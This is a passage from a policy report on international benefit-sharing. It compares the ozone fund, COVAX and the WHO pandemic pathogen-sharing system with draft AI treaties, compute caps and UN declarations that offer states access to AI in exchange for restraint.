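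The formula requires the cost to be "agreed", which leaves much to argue about. Sharma's *The phase continues* (1995) reports that India expected about $2 billion for its phase-out but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. A later account, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, put the net cost at around $1.6 billion and the approved funding at about $24 million over four years. Most of India's reductions were not yet due, so these figures make the fund look worse than it was. But India Environment Portal's *North rejects India`s plea* reports that donors wanted to cut the total to $1 billion, and that the head of the fund's secretariat accused India of charging twice, by seeking money to end production of one chemical while it expanded production of another. India got only a quarter of the projected cost of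 two projects to bring in Western technology.

Some donors also paid late. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their contributions for 1991 and 1992, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Even so, the fund had provided over $3 billion by 2014, as UNEP noted that year, and members later agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries had ended almost all their use of CFCs by 2010. The fund contributed to this, as did the trade limits and the falling price of substitutes.

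Recipients have some protection if the money does not arrive. Article 5, as amended in London, states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because this help was inadequate can notify the secretariat. The members must then consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until that meeting, nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against the country. The decision needs a majority in both groups, so the country cannot excuse itself permanently and donors cannot dismiss the complaint alone. Article IV of the nuclear treaty gives recipients no comparable protection.

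Developing countries also got new terms each time the treaty added chemicals. Most did not have to freeze their consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, until 2024, and they have until 2045 to cut it by 80 per cent. A smaller group has until 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent.

### Why COVAX missed its target

The ozone fund could pay for new equipment because manufacturers were willing to sell it. But in the first year of Covid-19 vaccination, buyers with money often found that manufacturers had already sold the doses to others.

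COVAX was a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly among countries. The WHO set it up in 2020 with Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine research. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. That September it cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion, and by the end of the year it had shipped only about 900 million. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by then.

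In mid-2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, rich states signed purchase agreements that gave them first claim on the output. Some, including Canada, reserved enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX had raised only about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020, so it signed many of its contracts later and had to wait longer for deliveries. The early orders did some good for everyone by helping manufacturers expand their factories before they had a product to sell, but they also meant that the poorest countries got vaccines last.

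Export restrictions then stopped doses that COVAX had already bought. COVAX's main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections rose in India, the government halted most exports. COVAX had received about 28 million doses from the company and was expecting up to 90 million more in March and April, but deliveries did not resume until November. The United States kept nearly all its early production for itself, and the European Union required export permits, which allowed Italy to block a shipment to Australia.

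The restriction that hurt COVAX most came from a developing country, which suggests that almost any producer will put its own people first in an emergency. Technical problems also hurt COVAX. It had counted on large supplies from the American company Novavax, whose vaccine did not get WHO approval until December 2021.

### A share of production in exchange for pathogens

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to give poorer countries a better place in the queue. WHO (2025) published the text, whose Article 12 sets up a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). It would work roughly like this:

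1. A state that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential quickly shares samples and genetic sequence data.
2. Researchers and companies use them to develop vaccines, medicines and tests. Participating manufacturers sign legally binding contracts with the WHO.
3. The WHO's director-general determines that a pandemic emergency exists.
4. Each participating manufacturer gives the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production as it comes off the line. At least 10 per cent must be a donation, and the company reserves the rest for the WHO at affordable prices.
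5. The WHO distributes the products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 5 million of them and aim to reserve another 5 million for sale to the WHO. The donation is firm, but the text allows "flexibility" on the remainder, depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity. Because the WHO would receive a share of current output, it would not have to wait until earlier customers had received their full orders. Health Policy Watch's *Country after country endorses pandemic agreement in enormous show of support* reports that South Africa's health minister, speaking for the African region, called the 20 per cent a "positive first step". Low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half of the world's people, so they would still need to buy more doses elsewhere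 or wait.

The contracts place the duty to supply directly on companies, so a government does not have to promise something it does not own. However, a company that never signs owes nothing. The definition of "participating manufacturer" is therefore important, and the treaty leaves it for an annex. Munoz Tellez (2025) records a proposal from the Group for Equity, an alliance of developing countries, to include universities, non-profits and government-owned bodies as well as companies.

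The WHO already has a smaller arrangement of this kind for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. Its refusal led to a 2011 framework under which manufacturers that use the WHO's flu samples sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other benefits. No flu pandemic has occurred since then, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let them.

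The Pandemic Agreement is much less firm with governments. Its members "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. They must "consider" setting aside part of their purchases for countries in difficulty, and they "should" avoid excessive stockpiles. None of these provisions clearly forbids an export ban like India's. If a government stopped a company from shipping the WHO's doses, other members would need that government's consent to take the dispute to arbitration. The annex has to make exports easier, so negotiators could still write a stricter rule there.

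### The unfinished annex

The treaty cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states, adopts the annex on PABS. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and WHO (2026) proposed that talks continue until May 2027.

The main dispute is over when companies must commit. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the developing countries' regional groups asked for standard, binding contracts at the September 2026 session. The African group wants manufacturers to sign before getting access to pathogen data, which regional centres would control. The European Union's chief negotiator has criticised this approach as "transactional". Indonesia replied, for the Group for Equity, that there is nothing unusual about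 wanting to know what each side has committed to.

Rich countries worry that such conditions will slow research. Chinese scientists put the genome of the Covid-19 virus in a public database in January 2020, which helped vaccine developers start quickly. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International. Anyone could use the data freely, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting product in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, objects that poorer countries would have lost their leverage by then, because a company that already had the data could refuse to sign. Her objection is strongest for countries whose markets matter little to companies.

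Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that basic definitions were also unsettled in October, including which pathogens the system would cover. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists further sessions for January, February and March 2027. As 2026 ends, no company has signed a PABS contract and no state is bound to share anything through the system.

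The United States, which has left the WHO, is signing its own agreements that exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these could undermine the system. If a major research country can get samples from each state separately, it has less reason to accept a common rule about what it owes in return.

### What an AI agreement could copy

Paying incremental costs would work best for duties that an AI treaty imposes. If members had to test models before using them in public services, a fund could compare the cost of a testing laboratory with what a country already spends, and pay the difference. This would help with the assessment gap. The formula works less well for everyday access to AI. A factory gives up CFCs once, but a hospital must pay for its AI service every month and will want each better model as it appears, so there is no obvious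 point at which donors have paid enough. The proposed UN fund for AI capacity would need another way to decide how much each country should get.

A fund also needs rules on who qualifies. In London, one country complained that its CFC use per person put it awkwardly between the rules for rich and poor members. Middle powers could have the same complaint about an AI fund if they were too rich to receive money but depended on foreign models.

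The nearest AI equivalent to a reserved share of vaccine output is a share of the computing capacity on which a company runs its models for customers. A treaty could reserve a percentage of that capacity for public services in non-leading states. It would have to specify the quality of the model as well as the quantity, or a company could meet its quota with an old one. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because an AI company would give up its share all the time, whereas vaccine makers would give up their 20 per cent only during a declared pandemic. Negotiators could limit the share to emergencies, such as a wave of cyberattacks in which many countries needed the best models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. But those models could also help an attacker, so the supplying state would probably insist on a right to refuse, which a vaccine supplier has less reason to demand.

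AI companies could sign supply contracts with an international body, much as vaccine makers would with the WHO. COVAX's experience supports pairing these contracts with a promise from each company's home government not to block delivery. AI recipients need that promise even more than vaccine recipients do, because a later export ban could cut off their API access but could not take back vaccines already delivered.

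An AI treaty could also borrow the protection in Article 5 and suspend some of a recipient's duties if promised access stopped. That would give suppliers a reason to keep their word. Suspending duties whose breach endangers everyone, such as the secure storage of dangerous models, would be unwise. Suspending reporting requirements or payments would be safer.

### What recipients have to bargain with

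India and China got a fund because their future emissions could harm the countries that paid for it. Very few states that don't lead in AI can make a comparable threat. A state with capital, engineers and cheap electricity might credibly threaten to train its own advanced models, or to host companies that want to avoid safety rules, if there is no agreement. Several Gulf and Asian states could perhaps do this, although most of them need chips that the United States could withhold. A low-income country with an unreliable electricity grid cannot make such a threat.

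Pathogen samples gave poorer countries another kind of leverage, because a new virus may appear first in a country with no pharmaceutical industry, and scientists elsewhere need samples at once. Data about local languages, health or farming gives them less leverage, because developers have already collected much of what is public and can build a very capable model without the rest. A country that withholds its data may mainly ensure that AI works badly for its own people. Reports of new failures or attacks could be more useful to trade. If a model causes harm in an unfamiliar way, the country where this first happens has evidence that developers everywhere would want quickly. But recognising that evidence takes trained investigators, so the assessment gap limits this option.

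Some middle powers could withhold lithography machines or memory chips, and others could restrict access to their markets. Under a version of Love's proposal, a company would have to sign a supply contract before selling AI services in any participating country. India or the European Union might be able to enforce this requirement alone. A company could easily leave a small country, so a small country would need to act with its neighbours.

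States struggle to bargain as a group when a leading state can offer each of them a separate deal. India's demand for compulsory technology transfer failed after China softened its stance, and American health agreements are now putting similar pressure on the pandemic talks. Low-income states are especially exposed because they most need what a separate deal offers and have the least to trade. An AI fund for them would probably depend on middle powers whose demands also cover low-income states, or on donors who decide, as the ozone donors did, that they will be harmed too if poorer countries cannot comply.

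## Draft AI treaties that offer access to states that join

Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have published designs for international AI agreements, some with full treaty text. Most would have states limit AI development, and several acknowledge that states will want something in return. The designs usually specify these limits in detail, often as numbers, and leave the reward to later negotiations.

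### A legal duty to talk about sharing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI models. Article II sets the limit at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Members would have to prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, transferring, possessing or using a model above the limit. Developers of models between 10²¹ FLOP and the limit would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits.

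The promise of access is in Article VII, a single sentence. Each member "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". This legal duty is even vaguer than the duty to share in the nuclear treaty, which at least mentions equipment, materials and information. Members only have to work towards measures that do not exist yet. A government would break the promise by refusing to talk or by negotiating in bad faith, which is hard to prove. Article XII requires states that disagree about the treaty to consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so a court would hear a complaint only if both sides agreed.

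Another problem is that Article VII promises benefits "globally" rather than only to members, so a state that stays out can expect as much as one that joins. The promise therefore gives governments no reason to sign, although it makes sense if the aim is to help poor countries.

The draft is more specific about ending access than about providing it. Article IV requires members to prepare and test plans for stopping dangerous AI, and one of its examples is withdrawing API access to a model that has begun to spread.

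### Institutions that would hold the technology

Other proposals would create a body to obtain or build AI and distribute it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi. It could buy access from frontier developers and set prices that poorer users can afford, or pay developers to build what the market neglects, such as models that work well in less common languages. It could also negotiate deeper access than companies normally sell. Developers often restrict what API customers can do so that competitors cannot copy their models, and this can rule out some socially useful applications.

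Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that governments could offer membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology as a reward for joining a safety regime. Members might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. This conflicts with the aim of helping underserved people, because access only works as a reward if non-members go without it. People in a poor country could then lose access because their government had refused to sign. Ho and colleagues also think it unclear whether such a body would be an effective way to promote development, since the obstacles go far beyond access.

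Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to train advanced models. Its members would prohibit all other training above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. All member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. MAGIC would release these results only after verifying their safety. If it later built general-purpose systems that it could control, members would share the profits from those too.

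MAGIC would choose scientists for their expertise, subject to security checks, and try to represent many countries, but not all members would take part in the research. It would vet its findings before sharing them with outside researchers, including those from member states. States that refused to join and members that broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

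Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to divide the benefits fairly but give no formula, so a government could not calculate its share. The timing is a bigger problem. Members would stop their own advanced training at the start, while MAGIC would first build models no more capable than existing ones and prove them safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for new evidence. A member could follow every rule for years and receive nothing, even if no one broke a promise. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address political feasibility, but governments would probably raise this delay as one of their first concerns.

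### Excluding states that stay out

Trager and eleven co-authors (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, checking whether each state's oversight of civilian AI met international standards. Other states could then refuse imports from uncertified countries if the supply chain involved AI. Ho and colleagues compare such limits to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries that the UN's aviation agency has not certified.

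To gain certification, a state would also have to restrict its own trade in AI products with uncertified states, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Each new member would therefore shrink the market open to the states still outside. Members would keep their trade but would not necessarily receive any AI. Even a country with no AI industry might need the certificate, for example if its factories use AI to design car parts for export. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive would be powerful if leading states such as the United States and China adopted the arrangement. Without them it might collapse, because few small countries would refuse American or Chinese goods.

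Belfield's proposal uses chips instead. It would create an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, monitors safety and promotes access and benefit sharing. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement could sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that comply with the agency's standards. A state that lost its supply could regain it by complying again. The threat of losing supply would remain effective because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile would soon be out of date.

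Suppliers might be able to disable chips after delivery. Belfield describes a chip that slows down or stops unless its security processor regularly receives signed approval from another party. This is meant to make smuggled chips useless, but a supplier could also use it against a lawful customer. A country with such chips in its own data centre would have little more independence than an API customer.

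Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could seem to divide states unequally, as the nuclear treaty does, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He thinks the agency would more likely start with American allies and without China. Ho and colleagues warn that such clubs, though they make decisions more easily, may struggle to bring in other countries later.

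Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits, particularly with members that would otherwise gain little. They would also act together to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, for example with controls on chips. O'Keefe presents the shared benefits partly as compensation for the burden of regulation, so negotiators could use that burden as a rough guide to how large the benefits should be.

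### Newer proposals, including a halt to superintelligence

After reviewing earlier drafts, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require outside audits of models above a compute threshold and oblige governments to pause development if their AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. None of its listed provisions promises anyone access or a share of the benefits, yet they conclude that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for states to join. They also reject exemptions for an international research institute, so a laboratory like MAGIC would face the same audits and pauses as a company.

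*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It sets out mechanisms negotiators could choose from and the conditions recipient countries need to meet before they can benefit. Separating money from technology is useful because a treaty can then promise one without the other. Dennis and colleagues give a financial example, an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Once the bond owned shares, a company could not cut it off as it could an API customer, but many fast-growing companies pay no dividends for years.

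Some of the newest drafts would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the first article of one such treaty, which it links to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members must not develop superintelligence or allow activities that bring it materially closer. They must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-member states. The article sets out only duties and offers no access to AI in return.

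*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that argues for a halt. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The paper suggests that benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage states to take part. This falls well short of a guarantee, since the paper does not specify how much access states would get or who would supply it.

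This access would partly replace what the agreement takes away. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university that now runs a larger cluster would have to move its work to a monitored site or stop that work. Members could still use existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their agreement would prohibit training another model on that scale, while Miotti's draft, read literally, would also prohibit people from possessing or using R1.

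| Proposal | Who would receive what | On what condition | Who decides | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's compute cap | All states: unspecified benefits of safe AI | None | Member states, by negotiation | The states concerned consult |
| Ho and colleagues' Collaborative | Underserved societies: affordable access and support; possibly members of a safety regime | For members, stricter regulation or military limits | A partnership of governments and companies | Presumably loss of access |
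| Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC | Members: verified scientific results, later profits | No advanced training outside MAGIC | MAGIC, under rules still to be written | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Trager's certification body | Certified states: continued trade | Adequate national regulation and limits on trade with uncertified states | International AI Organization | Presumably loss of certification, then of markets |
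| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Compliant states: advanced chips and help using AI | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | The agency and chip-exporting members | No new chips until the state complies |
| O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* | Coalition members: a share of AI's benefits | Domestic regulation and non-proliferation | The coalition | Presumably exclusion from the benefits |
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | No access promised | Audits above a compute threshold | National AI safety institutes | Governments pause unsafe models |
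| Scher and colleagues' halt | Members: possibly infrastructure for allowed uses | Limits on training and research, with monitoring | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the work |

Any penalties in these proposals apply to states or companies that break safety rules. Neither Miotti's draft nor the MAGIC paper provides a remedy for a member that complies but receives nothing in return, whereas the ozone treaty at least gives such a member a hearing.

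### When a state gains by joining

A government deciding whether to join has to compare an uncertain reward with what it could get by staying out. In a simple model, it joins if

p × A − c ≥ O

Here A is the value of the access on offer, and p is the government's estimate of the chance that suppliers will keep the promise. The value of what the state gives up by accepting restraint is c, which might include research, money for inspections or some control over national policy. O is the outside option, the value of what the state could obtain without joining, such as open-weight models or a separate deal with a company. Rearranging the terms gives the smallest p that would persuade the state to join, (O + c) ÷ A.

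The numbers below are illustrative and do not measure any real country:

| Case | A | c | O | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outside option | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Good outside option | 100 | 20 | 70 | 0.90 |
| Good outside option, more valuable offer | 150 | 20 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Poor outside option, less valuable offer | 70 | 20 | 40 | 0.86 |
| Very good outside option | 100 | 20 | 85 | None |

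If O rises from 40 to 70, perhaps because a capable new open-weight model appears, the government must be 90 per cent sure that the promise will be kept, up from 60 per cent. Few international promises are that reliable. If O were 85, even a guaranteed supply would not be enough, because full access is worth only 80 after subtracting what the government loses through restraint.

Suppliers can therefore attract members by making the offer more valuable or reliable, or by making the rules less burdensome. They can also make staying out worse, as Trager's import limits and Belfield's chip controls would. In the example, trade limits that lowered O from 70 to 40 would affect the decision as much as raising A from 100 to 150. But a government that joined only to avoid exclusion would be no better off than before the agreement existed, so a long list of members is weak evidence that the benefits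 are generous.

In the model, a state gets nothing if suppliers break their promise, but in practice it might still have something to use. Suppose members may keep open-weight models worth 30 to them if the promised access fails. With an O of 40, the smallest p then falls from 0.60 to about 0.43. Scher and colleagues' approach of letting members use existing models could provide this fallback, which a ban on possessing them would remove. A state that expected to become dependent on the access would need a higher p, because a broken promise would leave it worse off.

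The model also leaves out the safety that an agreement might bring. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign once they understand the danger of superintelligence. But if the agreement works, non-members become safer too, so a government may prefer to let others take on its obligations unless its own participation makes a difference. It may also doubt the case for a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that, even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it does not follow that a treaty is the best response or that states must adopt it now. The paper finds that the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the danger itself. A government that doubts either claim will need another reason to join, such as access.

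### Whether sharing would spread dangerous capabilities

An agreement that gives many states better AI could also help some of them, or criminals within them, cause harm. Ho and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty for their Collaborative, which would have to give powerful technology to a broad coalition to be worth joining. The most powerful systems are likely to be general-purpose and therefore open to misuse, and thieves may try to copy their weights from the computers that run them. Even systems for defence, such as those that find weaknesses in critical software, would probably come from highly capable general-purpose models.

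Ho and colleagues reply that the Collaborative would need a clear mandate, members who understood the risks, and tight controls on where its weights could go. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on many governments agreeing about which capabilities are dangerous and keeping to that judgment when a model is valuable. Security is difficult even for companies that run models only in their own data centres, and placing copies in more countries would give thieves more targets. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal groups and malicious insiders.

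MAGIC offers a better reply by proposing to share what a model produces while keeping the model itself secure. Every member can receive a new medicine without receiving the system that discovered it. Sharing money carries even less risk, though a recipient could spend it on chips. For uses that need a model, suppliers could offer a single-purpose model, an older one, or monitored access with limits on speed and volume. Research methods need more care. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique developed for safety reasons to get more capability out of small models might make the largest models much more powerful if it became public.

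The objection is strongest against sharing weights, unrestricted computing power and training methods, and much weaker against sharing money and scientific results. It still affects recipients who want to develop their own AI, because they most need the things suppliers have most reason to withhold. Adan and colleagues' framework includes both technology transfer and non-proliferation, so negotiators using it would have to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

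Precautions also make the offer less attractive. If suppliers removed dangerous capabilities, delayed each release and monitored every request, the value of access in the example might fall from 100 to 70. The smallest p would then rise from 0.60 to 0.86, even with a poor outside option. An agreement must offer something safe enough to share but clearly better than what states can already download, and the range between the two may be narrow. The range would be wider for defensive services, because a supplier could use a powerful model to find and repair faults in a member's power grid or hospital networks without giving the member any control over the model.

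### What leading states would gain

A leading state also has to gain from trading access for other countries' signatures, and it is not obvious that it would. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would end the American technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also think that the United States and China together could use their influence to bring in nearly all other states, and could sanction those that held out. If so, a generous promise of access seems unnecessary.

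But the same paper gives leading states a reason to care about other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Sanctions could deter some governments, but they also do some harm to the countries that impose them and give their targets a reason to hide their work. A state that gains from membership has more reason to let inspectors in and to report a secret project.

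The United States could also offer access purely out of self-interest. It might offer allies monitored use of unreleased models and ask them to stop dangerous AI tools from spreading through their territory. It might give Taiwan and other chip producers money or security guarantees in return for a reliable supply of hardware and stricter controls on sales to rivals. With a more secure lead, American developers could spend longer on safety tests. The Marshall Plan helped to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, and it also strengthened American alliances and created customers for American goods.

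This argument is convincing for modest commitments that require little of allies. It is less convincing if the United States wants a serious competitor to abandon advanced AI, because access that Washington could withdraw at any time would be poor compensation. China, for example, would probably ask for some control over how the United States developed and used its best systems, perhaps a veto over certain decisions. American leaders would be much more reluctant to share that power than to share benefits. A secure lead also might not make development safer, since the United States could use it to move faster.

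Paying states to close their AI programmes also gives other governments a reason to start or expand one, so that they can be compensated for closing it. If AI eventually made one country so powerful that it could break its promises without consequences, other governments would foresee this and consider its promises less likely to be kept long before it happened.

Self-interested offers are most likely to benefit states whose cooperation is hard to replace. Belfield notes that the main companies in the advanced chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a chip agreement needs active help from only a few governments. A low-income country, by contrast, has no plans to train a frontier model, so it would give up almost nothing by accepting restraint, and its outside option may be poor. With illustrative values of 60 for access (A), zero for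 the burden of restraint (c) and 10 for the outside option (O), it would gain by joining if the promise had more than a one-in-six chance of being kept. Suppliers would then have little need to make the promise reliable.

Such a country would have more leverage in negotiations over a worldwide halt than over a chip agreement among American allies, which would not need its signature. MAGIC and the agreement to stop superintelligence both depend on developers having nowhere to escape the rules, so even a small state could ask for something in return for closing its territory to them.

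## United Nations and summit promises without legal force

No state has signed any of the researchers' draft treaties. Governments have instead discussed access to AI at UN meetings and summits and endorsed texts that create no legal duties. Most of what the world's governments have jointly said about sharing AI comes from four such texts and one UN meeting, all dating from between September 2024 and November 2026.

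Diplomats choose the verbs in these documents carefully. States that "commit" to something make a political promise, while states that "call on" others only ask them to act. "Take note" is weaker still, and in 2001 the UN General Assembly confirmed that in its own documents the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

| Text or meeting | Main verb | Who backed it | What anyone must now do | What it offers other states |
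|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "commit" | UN members, by consensus | States: nothing by law. The UN Secretary-General had to report on financing and has done so | Help with skills, data, computing power and open models |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "take note" | 86 countries and, apparently, two international organisations | Nothing | Voluntary sharing of tools, methods and "foundational AI resources" |
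| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | No negotiated declaration | Open to all UN members | Nothing; it meets again in May 2027 | A place to discuss access |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | "call" | 22 leaders at its launch | Nothing | Scientific expertise and help with testing models |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | "call" | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Nothing | More investment and possibly a basic level of computing power |

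None of these promises entitles a state to use a frontier model. The Global Digital Compact comes closest, but it mentions only open models, which states can already download.

### The Global Digital Compact and the first Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Members had blocked a late Russian amendment, and Russia dissociated itself from the Compact after its adoption. In the Compact, governments commit to help countries, especially developing ones, build the capacity to access, develop, use and govern AI, partly through partnerships that widen access to open models, open training data and computing power. The Compact does not specify an amount, a date or a provider.

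The Assembly can only recommend action to states, but it can instruct the UN's own staff. This helps explain which parts of the Compact have produced results. The Compact provided for an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue, and both now exist. It also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. The report, published the following year, covered the need for money, the existing supply and a global fund proposed by Guterres's advisers. In a speech soon afterwards, Guterres listed some of the options, including donated computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships. Because the Assembly had asked only for voluntary options, no state had to pay for any of them.

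The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists bridging AI divides among its themes, along with risks, international cooperation and human oversight. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant discussions outside the General Assembly, since every UN member could join the talks on the Compact. Many of these governments had not taken part in the AI summits of the previous three years.

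Guterres used the Dialogue to ask for more than the Compact had. According to the United Nations, one of his priorities was "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries. That is close to the firm promise many of them want, but Guterres has no models to share and cannot order anyone to share theirs. In remarks published by the United Nations, he also said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

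The Assembly had designed the Dialogue to end with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments did not have to accept or reject Guterres's proposal. Some campaigners also wanted something other than access to foreign products. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights and environmental limits. Even a reliable, subsidised subscription to an American model would not meet that demand.

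### What governments signed in New Delhi

India, the first host from the Global South, put access at the centre of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, whereas earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France had focused more on safety and regulation. The summit's New Delhi Declaration describes good digital infrastructure and affordable internet connections as prerequisites for using AI. It also calls for better vocational training, including for public officials, and supports open-source AI "where appropriate", which leaves that judgement to each government.

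Reports differ on the number of signatories. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 86 countries in its headline but 88 "countries and international organisations" in its text. The figures agree if two of the 88 were organisations, and the European Union was certainly one. On either count, many more signed than at the Paris summit a year earlier, where 58 signed and the United States and Britain declined. Both countries signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia.

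The summit also announced seven frameworks, all voluntary and non-binding:

- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes "access to foundational AI resources" and innovation suited to local needs.
- The Global AI Impact Commons would help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.
- The Trusted AI Commons would collect technical tools, tests and good practice.
- The International Network of AI for Science Institutions would pool research capabilities.
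- A platform on social empowerment would share ways of using AI to include disadvantaged groups.
- A set of principles and a playbook deal with retraining workers.
- Another set of principles covers resilient and energy-efficient AI systems.

The Charter matters most for access, but its central phrase, "foundational AI resources", is very vague and could mean chips, datasets or trained models. A company could claim to support the Charter by publishing a small dataset, and a government by opening a training centre. If a signatory's hospitals asked for a frontier model, no other signatory would have to supply one or explain a refusal. The Charter also leaves national laws, including export controls, untouched.

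Some of the other frameworks may be more useful because contributors give up less. If an Indian team has built a reliable tool for identifying crop diseases, it can share its methods through the Impact Commons without losing anything, and an Ethiopian team can adapt them. The Trusted AI Commons could help with the assessment gap by giving regulators tests they could not afford to develop. Both depend on people with the time and training to adapt the material, but the declaration provides no funding for these people.

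The declaration requires very little of the countries that sign it, including the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and his government signed the next day. The two positions are compatible because taking note of voluntary frameworks gives no international body any authority. About a week earlier, the United States had been one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel. The panel cannot regulate anyone either, but it is a permanent UN body that can publish findings the US government dislikes. This suggests that the Trump administration will accept general language about sharing AI as long as it creates no institution. A fund with its own board and compulsory contributions would therefore probably meet much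 more resistance than the Charter did.

### What developing states asked for in September 2026

AI was a major subject at the General Assembly's annual debate that September. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the debate and counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, later told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the number was 135, compared with about 50 in 2025.

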